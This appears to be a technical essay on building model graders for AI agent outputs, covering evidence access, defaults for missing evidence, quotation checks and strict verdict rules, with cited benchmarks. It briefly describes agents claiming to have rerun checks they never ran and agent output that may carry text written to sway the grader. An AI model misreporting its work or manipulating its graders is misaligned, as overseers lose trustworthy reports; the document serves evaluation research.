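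In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the graders came closest to human raters where the rubric's wording described something visible in the text. They fell short where the researchers thought the raters had relied on something unwritten, such as how an essay compared with those of other language learners. The researchers couldn't separate this explanation from others, including a tendency among models to avoid giving top marks.

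For the ledger, an accountant might pass "a bookkeeping slip in March" because the firm's clients know what it means. Five graders without that information could all fail it. A more detailed assertion written by a model wouldn't help unless someone told the model about the convention. When people and graders disagree about an assertion, the evaluator should ask the people which rule they applied and write it down.

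### Which part of the record settles the assertion

Even a perfectly worded assertion is useless if the grader can't see the relevant evidence. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a savings report. The assistant replies only that it has updated the report. Behind that reply are 51 recorded events, and 30 assertions to check. Three of them need different parts of the record:

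- The stored savings goal is $20,000. The grader can read this in the saved data.
- The Amazon total in the report matches the account data. The grader has to compare the saved report, which gives $1,147, with the figure that the assistant retrieved earlier, $1,832.48.
- The assistant consulted a particular bank account before it reported the total. Only the transcript shows the order.

A3 is like the last of these: a grader that sees only the client summary can do no better than guess.

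Mohammadi tested such guesses by putting six faults into correct refund runs. Four of the faults, including a refund issued without the required eligibility check, left the agent's final reply unchanged. When his 14-billion-parameter judge read only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these four faults, depending on the fault. Those rates are misleading, because the judge was responding to the kind of request and flagged the original, correct runs exactly as often.

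Mohammadi then gave the same model the full transcript and told it to check each step. It flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. When it saw the full transcript but was told to judge only the reply, it flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than their correct originals, rather than 100. The evaluator should therefore supply the transcript and word the assertion so that the grader checks the steps in it. "The agent reran the reconciliation" does this better than "the reconciliation is reliable".

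### An agent's statement is not proof

An agent can write "I reran the reconciliation and everything matches" without having run anything. Under RuVerBench's rules, annotators could not count a plan as proof that the agent carried it out, and where it mattered they had to inspect both the command and its result.

Graders that can't see the tool results tend to accept a fluent answer. *GroundEval* (2026) describes an agent that had to find out whether a colleague had created a certain page on a company's internal site. The agent answered that no such page existed, but it had never opened the document that would have proved it wrong. Two graders scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85, and one praised the agent for checking all activity on that date. They saw only the question and the answer, so they could not have discovered the omission. This is a single case, from a project that proposes to replace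 model graders with code.

Even the full transcript is sometimes not enough to check an assertion. If an assertion requires the agent to find the cheapest option, the transcript shows only the options the agent looked at. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within what users have authorised, therefore gives its grader facts from the test environment. Under the grader's instructions, the agent's own claim isn't sufficient, and an agent that overlooks a cheaper qualifying option hasn't met the criterion.

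### Graders that can open files

An evaluator can paste the evidence into the grader's prompt or let the grader look for it, and agent-exam supports both. Its standard grader reads the assertion, the final response and the transcript, but not the files that the agent wrote. A second kind can open and search a copy of those files but can't change them. If the firm wanted a model to check whether the March figure in the summary matches the one in the ledger, it would need the second kind, unless it pasted both figures into the prompt.

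*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared graders that only read text with graders that could use tools, on 516 outputs from 155 tasks. The tasks involved web research, files and databases, and office programs. A grader with tools could run its own searches, query a restored copy of the database or inspect the document the agent had left. On average, tools raised F1 by 0.13, to 0.72. To limit costs, Shi and colleagues gave tools only to GPT-5 mini on a low reasoning setting and to DeepSeek V3.2. Both are well behind the best current models, so a stronger grader with tools could score above 0.72.

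Sanayei and colleagues ran five checking systems on GPT-5.6 Sol and compared their verdicts with human ones on 2,586 assertions about a personal assistant. F1 here measures how well each system identified the assertions that failed.

| System | What it could inspect | F1 | Cost of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Final reply | 0.65 | $76 |
| Gandalf | Final files and data | 0.92 | $388 |
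| Archipelago | Changes to files and data | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Sauron | Final files and data, transcript | 0.96 | $298 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final files and data, transcript | 0.52 | $235 |

The largest gain came from letting the grader see what the assistant had left behind as well as what it reported. Adding the transcript helped less. More access didn't guarantee accuracy, since Agent-as-a-Judge had the same access as the best system and did worst of all. Its workflow was designed for code-generation tasks, so it may have looked in the wrong places. The table doesn't isolate the value of each part of the record, because the systems differ in many ways besides access and the researchers built one of them, Sauron, themselves.

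Sauron's lead over Gandalf was wider on assertions about the assistant's actions, at 0.97 to 0.90. Gandalf's 0.90 is still high for a system that never saw the transcript. Many actions probably leave some trace in the final files, such as a figure the assistant could only have got from a certain account, but a rerun that changes nothing, as in A3, may leave no trace.

### Shortened transcripts

Long transcripts often reach the grader with parts missing. agent-exam limits the transcript to 50 kilobytes by cutting out the middle. It also keeps at most 1,000 characters of each tool result. An average coding transcript in RuVerBench has 49,400 tokens, which is about 200 kilobytes at four characters per token, so only about a quarter of it would fit.

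As with the code check for A3, a cut that hides the rerun can cause a false fail. A cut that hides a later edit can cause a false pass, because the grader sees a rerun after what looks like the last edit. The limit on tool results can also hide a line reporting that the rerun stopped with an error.

Evaluators can reduce these errors by having code select the relevant steps, as in the combined check for A3, instead of cutting the record at a fixed point. If part of the record must be omitted, they can mark the gap with a note to the grader that the record is incomplete. The record may also contain text that the agent wrote to influence the grader, so evaluators should clearly mark the output as material to judge, not as instructions to follow.

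### How many assertions per call

An evaluator who sends a long transcript to a model pays for all of it each time, so sending several assertions with it saves money. Peng and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy by having six models judge the assertions in a fifth of RuVerBench, both one at a time and in batches of different sizes.

On research reports, batching assertions changed the scores only slightly, raising some and lowering others. On coding transcripts, every model's accuracy fell, often by ten points or more, once a call contained four or five assertions. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the evidence being spread across commands, edits, errors and repairs, so that each extra assertion requires another search through the same long text.

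The size of each model's loss is uncertain. The sample is a fifth of the coding set, or about 170 assertions, and only about 29 of them fail if it has the same mix as the full set. A few changed verdicts would then move fail recall by ten points. The decline across all six models is stronger evidence than any single model's figure.

Grouping may do less harm when the grader doesn't have to read the whole transcript. Sauron groups assertions that are likely to rest on the same evidence, fetches only short extracts, and gives each assertion its own verdict. In the savings example, one look at the account data serves both the Amazon total and the order of the assistant's steps. The firm could reasonably put A2 and A4 in one call, since both concern a short summary, but A3 should have its own call.

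## Deciding what missing evidence means

Some cases remain undecided even with a clear assertion and a good record. The transcript may break off before the agent's last step, or the agent may have worked in a program that keeps no log. An evaluator needs two rules for these cases. The **evidence standard** sets what a grader must find before it may pass an output. The **default rule** sets the verdict (pass, fail or unknown) when the record shows neither that the assertion holds nor that it fails.

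A single instruction often contains both a standard and a default. "Pass only if the record shows that the assertion holds; otherwise fail" sets the standard in its first half and the default in its second. An evaluator could keep the standard and change the default by replacing the second half with "fail only if the record shows that it does not hold; otherwise answer unknown".

The table shows different combinations applied to A3, the assertion that the agent reran the reconciliation after its last edit. For A3, a strict standard requires the command and its result, while a loose standard also accepts the agent's claim that it did so.

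| What the grader finds | Strict, default unknown | Strict, default fail | Loose, default fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished rerun after the last edit | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Part of the transcript missing; the agent says it reran | Unknown | Fail | Pass |
| Part of the transcript missing; no mention of a rerun | Unknown | Fail | Fail |
| A complete transcript with no rerun | Fail | Fail | Fail |

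If a grader can answer only "pass" or "fail", requiring evidence for a pass means it must fail every assertion the record doesn't address. People therefore treat "require evidence for a pass" and "fail when evidence is missing" as the same rule. The two rules give different verdicts when the grader can also answer "unknown" or when the record contains weak support.

Failing an assertion by default when evidence is missing doesn't protect the firm from an agent that falsely claims it did a rerun. If the grader accepts the claim as support, it doesn't treat the evidence as missing, so the default never applies. Preventing that false pass requires a stricter standard for what counts as support.

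### One hundred outputs

Suppose a grader checks one assertion on 100 outputs. It finds support in 70, a contradiction in 10 and nothing either way in 20. The reported pass rate depends on the default:

| Treatment of the 20 silent outputs | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fail | 70% |
| Pass | 90% |
| Unknown, reported as a range | 70% to 90% |
| Unknown, left out of the total | 70 / 80 = 87.5% |

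The range covers every possibility for the silent outputs, but it assumes that the other 80 verdicts are right. The 87.5% figure also assumes that the assertion holds as often for silent outputs as for decided ones. That is plausible if a logging fault deleted transcripts at random, but less so if agents that skip a step also tend not to mention it.

Leaving unknowns out of the total also rewards an agent for hiding its failures. If the 10 contradicted outputs had left no trace either, the rate among decided cases would be 70 out of 70.

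The default can change which of two agents looks better. Suppose the figures above belong to agent X, and agent Y has 78 supported outputs, 20 contradicted and 2 silent. Y leads by 78% to 70% if silent outputs fail by default, but X leads by 90% to 80% if they pass. The ranges, 70–90% for X and 78–80% for Y, overlap, so we can't tell from the records which agent is better.

Suppose an accountant investigates all 100 of X's outputs and finds that the assertion holds in 80: 69 of the supported outputs, 11 of the silent ones and none of the contradicted ones. Failing the silent outputs by default produces 11 false fails and 1 false pass, so accuracy is 88% and balanced accuracy is 90.6%. Passing them by default produces 10 false passes and no false fails, so accuracy is 90% and balanced accuracy is 75%. Which default is better depends on the measure, and both give a pass rate ten points away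 from the true 80%.

### When silence points to failure

Whether silence suggests failure depends on how likely the grader was to find support if the assertion held. Three quantities settle it:

- *p* is the chance that the assertion holds, before anyone looks at the record.
- *d* is the chance that the grader finds support when the assertion holds.
- *e* is the chance that it finds apparent support when the assertion does not hold, such as a false claim by the agent.

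A share *p*(1 − *d*) of all outputs meets the assertion but yields no support, and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) fails it and yields none. The chance that the assertion holds when the grader has found no support is therefore

P(holds, given none found) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)]

Among 1,000 outputs with *p* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.05, the assertion holds in 800 and fails in 200. The grader finds no support in 190 of those 200. If *d* is 0.95, it also misses the support in 40 of the 800, so the assertion holds in only 40 of the 230 outputs where the grader finds no support, or 17%. If *d* is 0.5, the grader misses the support in 400 of the 800, and the share rises to 400 of 590, or 68%.

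In the second case, failing every silent output would be wrong about two times in three. With these values of *p* and *e*, silence makes failure more likely than success only if *d* is above about 0.76. If *d* equals *e*, silence carries no information, so the chance of success stays at 80%.

The formula groups together all outputs without support, including those with a contradiction. If the grader finds contradictions in a share *c* of the failing outputs, removing them from the group changes (1 − *e*) to (1 − *e* − *c*). For agent X, *d* is 69/80, *e* is 1/20 and *c* is 10/20. The chance that the assertion holds when the grader finds neither support nor a contradiction is then 55%, which matches the accountant's 11 out of 20.

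An evaluator can estimate *d* by taking outputs for which people have confirmed the assertion and counting how often the grader finds the support. The evaluator can estimate *p* from earlier human labels. Both values depend on the assertion and on the record the grader is given. For A3, *d* may be close to 1 with a full transcript and close to 0 with only the client summary, so using one default for all assertions will work poorly for some of them.

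### Why the record is silent

A2 (the summary states the cause of the March discrepancy) is about the content of a document. If the grader has the whole summary and finds no cause in it, the assertion is false, and the agent has failed to supply the evidence it was supposed to. A3 is about an event, which may have happened even if the grader can't see it.

In their guidelines, Peng and colleagues told human annotators to mark an assertion as not satisfied if the required evidence was absent from the output. If the context was missing, or the evidence didn't allow a reproducible decision, annotators were to flag the item instead of guessing.

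A grader without that option can penalise a system for something the evaluator didn't collect. In *K-Dense BYOK*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared their company's AI research assistant with two rival products on 20 scientific prompts. A model judge scored the folder of files each product delivered. None of the 20 folders from one rival, Anthropic's Claude Science, contained a record of the software environment (the language version and packages behind the results). The judge rated Claude Science close to zero on the two criteria that depended on this record.

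However, Anthropic's documentation describes an environment record for each result. The application may have kept it without exporting it, and Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't open the application to check. The assertion "The delivered folder contains an environment record" is therefore false for all 20 folders, but "The application records its environment" is undecided. The low score is a fair judgment of what a colleague would receive, but it doesn't show what the product can do.

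A grader may also lack evidence because it can't run a check. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a grader that inspects files and runs programs, and used it to choose the best of five recorded runs on each task in a benchmark of terminal work. On the 36 tasks that had both good and bad runs, the grader picked a good run 30 times, compared with 24 for a method that used the same model to score transcripts.

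In two of the grader's six misses, the decisive check needed software that the test environment couldn't run. In one of these, which involved an image-segmentation model, the grader marked all five runs "unverified". This gave it little basis for choosing between them but did point to the faulty set-up. A default of fail would have rejected all five, including the good ones, and made the set-up fault look like five bad runs.

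### Weighing the two errors

The default should also depend on how much harm each error does. Let *h* be the probability that an assertion holds when the evidence for it is missing. Passing the assertion has an expected loss of (1 − *h*) times the loss from a false pass, and failing it has an expected loss of *h* times the loss from a false fail. The loss from recording "unknown" is the effort needed to investigate.

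Suppose a false pass on A3 costs the firm $300, because a client receives unchecked accounts. A false fail costs $30, because someone redoes work that was already correct. An employee can settle a doubtful case for $10.

| Chance that a silent case holds | Pass | Fail | Unknown, then review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | $248 | $5 | $10 |
| 68% | $97 | $20 | $10 |

The firm should record a fail without investigating at 17%, but record "unknown" and have someone review the case at 68%. If review isn't possible, it should pass cases with missing evidence only if more than 91% of them hold, since 300 / (300 + 30) = 0.91. These calculations help the firm decide what to do with each output. A firm that wants to know how often its agent succeeds still needs the range, because a default chosen to avoid expensive errors distorts the pass rate.

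In law exams, which can decide who enters a profession, false fails can be the more serious error. Nagl explains that under German law an examiner must not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, and that courts fully review whether examiners have followed this rule. If a student's solution isn't listed in the marking scheme, a grader will find no match, but that doesn't show that the solution is wrong. Nagl proposes that the grader flag such solutions for the examiner. He found no study that had tested a grader on defensible alternatives, so it isn't known how often graders would recognise them.

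### Prohibitions

A4 (the summary discloses no employee's salary) reverses the default, so missing evidence means a pass. Unlike A2, A4 can't be proved by quoting a passage, because a summary complies with it by not mentioning salaries. A grader that took "no evidence means fail" literally would fail every compliant summary.

A grader shows that an output obeys a prohibition by searching all the relevant material and finding no violation. For A4, this means reading the whole summary, comparing its names and amounts with the payroll, and considering indirect wording, such as a remark about what the new clerk costs. The grader can record the files and sections it read, the terms it searched for, and any passage about pay, with the reason that passage is harmless. Without this record, "no salary found" is weak evidence, because a grader that stopped after the first paragraph could write the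 same thing.

The earlier numbers show the reversal. Again let 80% of outputs meet the assertion. Suppose the search finds 95% of real disclosures and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean summaries. If it finds nothing, the chance that A4 holds is

0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 99%

For A3, at the same rates, finding nothing lowered the chance that the assertion was true from 80% to 17%. For the assertion that the summary discloses no salaries, finding nothing raises the chance from 80% to 88% if the search catches only half of the disclosures. If nobody searches, the chance stays at 80%, so an unread summary should get "unknown" and not a pass.

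Peng and colleagues applied the same principle to their annotators, who could not mark an assertion as satisfied merely because no violation was immediately visible. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, acting as a grader, made the kind of error this rule is meant to prevent. An assertion required all the information in a report to come from 2019 to 2023. Gemini passed the report because its stated period was correct, but missed evidence in the text from outside that period.

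Assertions with "all", "every" or "only" generally contain a prohibition of this kind, and they can be wrongly passed after a narrow search. In one task that Sun and colleagues examined, an agent had to write a fast program for a calculation on matrices (grids of numbers) up to 10 by 10, and every result had to satisfy a stated equation. The program got full marks on the benchmark's correctness tests, which tried only one matrix of each size, nine in all. The grader tested 4,083 inputs and refuted the claim about every matrix by finding one for which the equation failed.

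A3 also contains an implicit prohibition. "The agent reran the reconciliation after its last edit" means a rerun took place and no edit followed it. The grader can cite the rerun, but it has to search the rest of the transcript to rule out a later edit.

A proven violation stands even when other evidence is missing. If half the summary is missing and the other half gives the clerk's pay, A4 fails whatever the missing half contains. But an agent can satisfy A4 by writing nothing, so the firm also needs A2. Anthropic likewise recommends testing both when a behaviour should occur and when it shouldn't. Its team did this for web search, because tests that only rewarded searching could have produced a model that searched for almost everything.

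### Published rules compared

Published instructions for graders combine the two rules in different ways. *Grader Agent*, the grading file of a tool called skill-creator, requires the grader to fail any assertion it can't verify. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) describes a method in which a model checks several answers to a problem and uses what it finds to write better ones. The method's grader needs evidence for a fail as well as for a pass.

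| Rules | Needed for a pass | If the record is silent | Needed for a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grader Agent* | Specific evidence of real completion | Fail | Lack of good evidence is enough |
| Anthropic | Set by each evaluator | Unknown | Set by each evaluator |
| Brueckner and colleagues | Affirmative evidence, for the top score of 4 | No credit | A score from 0 to 4 replaces pass and fail |
| Tomihari and Ichikawa | Cited support | Unknown | A cited counterexample |
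| Sun and colleagues | Every check holds, at least one of them on the delivered result | Partial or unverified | A conclusive counterexample |

Anthropic gives the grader an "Unknown" option to keep it from inventing an answer. This provides a default for when evidence is missing, but doesn't define what counts as sufficient evidence. A grader could follow the rule and still accept the agent's own statement as evidence that the rerun happened.

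*Grader Agent* sets a high standard for passing, and its default verdict is fail. Verdicts are only true or false, so a contradicted assertion and an unverifiable one lower the pass rate equally. The written explanation for each verdict shows whether the assertion was contradicted or unverifiable. The file also instructs the grader to criticise the assertions themselves, including any it can't verify from the available outputs. A firm can use this feedback to repair the record or the wording of an assertion, but it will blame the agent if it reads only the pass rate.

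The file also tells the grader to fail an assertion that is technically satisfied if the underlying result is wrong. Suppose the ledger has a row for each of 12 months, as A1 requires, but the figures are nonsense. A grader following this rule could fail A1. Peng and colleagues told their annotators not to add requirements that the assertion doesn't state, so they would have labelled A1 as satisfied. The rule in *Grader Agent* protects against assertions that are too easy to pass, but it makes verdicts harder to interpret and to compare with human labels. It is cleaner to pass A1 and add an assertion about the figures, and the file encourages this by asking for criticism.

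Brueckner and colleagues require affirmative evidence for the top score, so finding no problem isn't enough to earn it. Their judge also gives no credit for an analysis just because a report describes it. The lowest score, zero, covers both missing work and work that the evidence contradicts, so a reader who sees only the score can't tell which occurred.

Tomihari and Ichikawa enforce their standard partly with code. The grader has to cite numbered items from the record, and the program replaces any "satisfied" or "violated" verdict that lacks valid evidence with "unknown". An unknown also has little influence on an answer's score. The grader gives probabilities for the three verdicts, and the program weights each judgment by

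weight = *g* × (1 − *u*) × (1 − *H* / log 3)

Here *g* is 1 if the judgment rests on evidence and 0 if it doesn't, *u* is the probability of "unknown", and *H* is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. The program multiplies this weight by the logarithm of the odds of "satisfied" against "violated" and adds the result to its starting log-odds.

If a requirement's score starts at 0.5, a well-grounded judgment of 90% satisfied, 5% violated and 5% unknown has a weight of 0.61 and raises the score to 0.85. A judgment of 90% unknown, with the rest split evenly between satisfied and violated, leaves the score at 0.5.

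The program then multiplies the scores of all essential requirements. Three scores of 0.85 give 0.61, but two of 0.85 and one of 0.5 give 0.36, so an answer with an unknown still scores lower than one with proof. If no answer reaches 0.5, or if at least three judgments on essential requirements remain unknown, the method writes new answers. Compared with a method that only chose among existing answers, it did better on nine of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, tied on four and did worse on three. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the "unknown" verdict contributed.

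Sun and colleagues draw the finest distinctions between kinds of doubt. They label each check "holds", "refuted", "unavailable" or "failed", where "failed" means that the check itself broke down. If every check that ran holds but another was unavailable, the overall verdict is "partial". If every check holds but all the evidence comes from the transcript, the verdict is "unverified", because nobody has inspected the delivered result. They also don't treat an output as refuted when the evidence against it is weak.

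A strict standard still depends on the grader's judgment of the evidence. In two of the six misses, the grader verified a bad run by relying on files the agent had left behind. In two others, it rejected the only good run because it read a clause of the task too literally.

### Putting the rules into a prompt

Peng and colleagues used a two-verdict prompt for coding transcripts. It defined "success" as clearly following a requirement, and "fail" as clearly violating it or not following it when it applied. It didn't cover transcripts with no evidence either way. Their human annotators needed affirmative evidence to give a positive label, so the graders and the annotators followed somewhat different rules.

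The researchers also tested two additions to this prompt on a fifth of RuVerBench. The strict version allowed "success" only if the output explicitly and completely satisfied the assertion, and required "fail" if it did so only implicitly, ambiguously or partially, or if a key detail was missing. The flexible version accepted different wording or ordering with the same meaning. The table gives each model's usual balanced accuracy on all the coding assertions, then the change in points from each addition on the smaller sample.

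| Model | Usual score | Flexible | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.3 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.3 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.8 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 78.7 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.0 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

Strict wording helped the three weaker models and hurt the three stronger ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that weaker models are more sensitive to how a prompt is phrased. Another explanation may be that the weaker models had been too lenient, so strict wording corrected them but made the stronger models reject good work. Separate pass and fail recalls would help test this, but the researchers report only the combined score. On research reports, the effects were smaller, from −4.0 to +1.0 points for strict wording and from −2.5 to +2.4 for flexible wording.

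The individual figures are as uncertain as those from the batching test, which used the same small sample. Two or three changed verdicts in the smallest assertion category could account for the 9.2-point drop. The results are good evidence that no single wording suits every grader, but they are not a reliable guide to how much a particular model will gain or lose.

The strict version also combined two changes, a higher standard for a pass and an instruction to fail doubtful cases, so the test can't show which one mattered. An evaluator could find out by testing each standard with a default of "fail" and with a default of "unknown" on the same human-labelled outputs.

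For the ledger task, the firm could give its graders a separate pair of rules for each assertion:

| Assertion | Evidence needed for a pass | Verdict if the grader finds none |
|---|---|---|
| A1: a row for each of 12 months | All 12 months in the file | Fail, if the file is complete |
| A2: the cause of the March discrepancy | A passage that gives the duplicated invoice as the cause | Fail, if the summary is complete |
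| A3: a rerun after the last edit | A finished rerun and no later edit | Fail, if the transcript is complete; otherwise unknown |
| A4: no employee's salary | A search of the whole summary that finds no disclosure | Unknown, if any part is missing or unread |

If a file or summary doesn't reach the grader, A1 and A2 also become unknown. The grader should give a reason with each "unknown" so the firm knows what to repair. If most unknowns on A3 come from transcripts that the grading tool cut short, the firm should change the tool's limit before it changes the agent.

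## Making the grader cite evidence and notice omissions

A grader told to cite specific evidence for every pass may still give a convincing reason based on a passage that isn't in the record. An evaluator can guard against this by making the grader copy out the passage it relies on, so that code can search the record for it. Omissions need a different method, because a grader has no passage to copy when something is missing.

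### Checking a quotation

For A2 (the summary states the cause of the March discrepancy), the check could work like this:

1. Code splits the client summary into numbered sentences.
2. The grader returns its verdict, the number of the sentence it relies on and the exact words.
3. Code searches that sentence for the words, ignoring differences in spacing and in the style of quotation marks.
4. If the words are there, the verdict stands for now. If not, code runs the grader again and tells it which quotation failed.
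5. If the new quotation fails too, a person decides.

An output shouldn't fail just because the search can't find the grader's quotation in it, since that mistake is the grader's. For example, if the agent wrote that "one suplier invoice was in the ledger twice" and the grader corrected the spelling while copying, the search would find nothing, even though the summary gives the cause. Code should also reject very short quotations, since a word like "March" will appear in almost any sentence about the discrepancy.

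Finding the words answers only one of three questions about a quotation:

| Question | Who can answer it | A quotation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does the passage exist? | Code | "The ledger listed the invoice twice", when the summary has no such sentence |
| Does it mean what the grader claims? | A second reader, model or human | "We checked whether the ledger listed any invoice twice", cited as a statement of the cause |
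| Does it satisfy the assertion? | A reader who has the assertion's exact wording | "A data-entry error caused the March difference", which gives a cause but not the one A2 requires |

Nagl makes the same point about law exams, where a quote shows the examiner a passage but doesn't establish that the answer meets the criterion. The quote still saves work, because an accountant who doubts a verdict can start with one quoted sentence instead of the whole record.

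### RULERS, a system with quotation checks

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built such a check into RULERS, a system that scores texts such as student essays. It has three stages:

1. A model turns the scoring guide into a checklist of 20 items and assigns each item a type of evidence. The program then locks the checklist and uses it unchanged for every text, so the grader can't reinterpret the guide each time.
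2. The program splits the text into numbered sentences and paragraphs. The grader rates each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites its evidence. Code checks each quotation against the sentence or paragraph it is supposed to come from.
3. The program adjusts the results to the human scale, using 200 texts that people have already scored.

In RULERS, the type of evidence depends on the item. A single sentence can show a grammar error, but showing how an argument develops takes a paragraph. For tone, the grader writes a short description and supports it with sample passages. When no short quotation can settle an item, RULERS lowers its confidence or refers it for human review. It also treats invalid quotations as a sign that the scoring may be unreliable, and doesn't automatically take marks off the essay for them.

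In one worked example, the grader assessed a student essay urging people to join a programme called the Seagoing Cowboys. All eight pieces of evidence passed the code check. On whether the essay puts its reasons in a coherent order, the grader gave partial credit and quoted the sentence in which the student promises "a few different reasons". That quotation is accurate, but it isn't evidence of how the reasons are ordered.

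Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with four other scoring methods, using four models on four sets of texts. They measured agreement with human scores with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. RULERS had the highest agreement in 14 of the 16 combinations. With GPT-4o-mini on argumentative essays, its kappa was 0.71, compared with 0.46 when the same model simply gave a score.

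Part of that lead comes from the 200 human-scored texts. When the researchers applied the same final adjustment to the simple method, its score rose to 0.54. On a set of summaries, the adjustment left RULERS only 0.01 ahead of a plain checklist method.

Removing only the quotation step lowered agreement on all four sets, by 0.02 to 0.05. The drops were consistent but about as large as the standard errors, so they are weak evidence that quotations improve accuracy. Hong and colleagues don't report how often quotations failed, so any benefit may have come from code catching invented passages or from the model reading more carefully because it had to find quotations. RULERS used about 4,800 tokens per essay, compared with about 1,400 for simple scoring. The tests used models from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, which are well behind current ones.

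### What strict rules cost

If a grader must return its evidence in a fixed format, an evaluator can write rules that reject any verdict the evidence doesn't seem to support. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of such rules in fact-checking. Its task is similar to grading, with a claim in place of the assertion and up to eight retrieved passages in place of the record.

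A 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.5 9B, judged 293 claims as "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". It also marked which passages spoke for or against the claim, how confident it was about each, and how much of the claim they covered. Four rules then checked its reply:

- **Stance:** a "supported" or "refuted" verdict needs at least one passage that the model marked the same way, with confidence of 0.6 or more.
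- **Coverage:** a "supported" verdict needs the model to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- **Conflict:** a "conflicting evidence" verdict needs passages on both sides, and passages on both sides need that verdict.
- **Attribution:** if the claim seems to report what somebody said, a second model call checks that the passages establish the speaker, the statement and its date.

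If a verdict broke a rule, the program replaced it with "not enough information".

One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model had a passage saying that the holiday honours exactly those contributions. It correctly reasoned that the claim was false and marked the passage as refuting it, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The stance rule found no supporting passage for that verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

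The model made the same mistake on five claims, and each time its marks on the passages supported the right answer. A program could have detected the contradiction and either asked the model again or taken the verdict from the marks.

In this test the system searched small collections built from the evidence that human annotators had used, so it nearly always found what it needed. But it still answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The model had been given the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself left 15 of those 33 undecided, and the rules overturned its verdict on the other 18.

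The rules changed 24 verdicts in all, including some on claims where "not enough information" was the right answer:

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Attribution | 10 | 7 | 1 |

On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, the rules lowered the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. On the other 193 claims, which come from Wikipedia, the number rose from 149 to 150.

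The attribution rule caused most of the new errors, partly because a list of words triggered it. For example, the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states. (In Nigeria)" matched the verb on the list, so the rule classed the sentence as a report of somebody's words. The conflict rule changed only verdicts that were already wrong.

In some of the 15 cases where the model itself declined, it required an explicit statement where the annotators had accepted an inference. For example, it didn't accept a passage calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film as proof that it isn't a horror film. In other cases it didn't take a simple step, such as dividing two stated numbers to check a percentage. These explanations are tentative, because Claude proposed the categories and no independent reader validated them. They suggest that it would help to state in the assertion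 which inferences the grader may draw.

The effect of a rule also depends on the grader. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical passages and applied every rule except attribution. The results ranged from four correct verdicts gained to 15 lost. The model that lost 15, Muse Glimmer, often reported low coverage for claims it had judged correctly, and the coverage rule overturned 15 of its verdicts. An evaluator should therefore test each rule on human-labelled cases with the grader they plan to use, and count how many verdicts the rule corrects and how many it makes wrong. The counts from this study may not carry over to new claims, because the researchers used all 293 claims while developing the system.

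### Verdicts without evidence

Rules like these exist because models also give definite verdicts when they have too little evidence. The annotators had found too little evidence for 65 of the Wikipedia claims. For 39 of these, the small collections contained nothing on the subject, and the system got one wrong. For the other 26, the collections contained sentences about a related claim, and the system got 15 wrong. When Pavlíček and colleagues let the system search all of Wikipedia, it handled only 14 of the 65 correctly, down from 49, and nearly all its errors were definite verdicts. Some of those verdicts may rest on evidence that the annotators missed. But the results from the small collections suggest that a model easily recognises missing evidence when the record is off the subject, but often fails to when the record contains something similar. Ledger summaries mostly present the harder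 case, since a summary that omits the cause of the March discrepancy will usually still discuss March.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, replaced the evidence for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims with passages that annotators had written for other claims on similar topics. The 9-billion-parameter model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the claims, and 27 of those verdicts matched the annotators' labels. These 43 can't all be counted as errors, because a passage may happen to be relevant to the claim or the model may have learned the answer in training. In the second case, a grader that requires affirmative evidence should still decline to give a definite verdict, because nobody can check a verdict that rests on what the model learned in training.

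A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family gave a definite verdict on only 21 of the 300 claims. When the researchers restored the evidence, it was right on 156 claims, compared with 186 for the smaller model. It answered "not enough information" on 151, compared with 93. One claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage described the attack and the prison sentence but didn't name the men, and the smaller model accepted the claim while the larger one declined to give a verdict. The larger model was less likely to give a verdict whether or not the evidence was there, and it was no better at detecting when evidence was missing. The researchers had developed the prompt on the smaller model, which may account for part of the difference.

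The companion study also tested a way to check what a quotation means. Two model calls propose passages for and against the claim, and code verifies the quotations. Another call, the auditor, reads each quotation without being told which side it is meant to support. A finding counts only if the auditor and the proposer read it the same way, and code then computes the verdict from the remaining findings.

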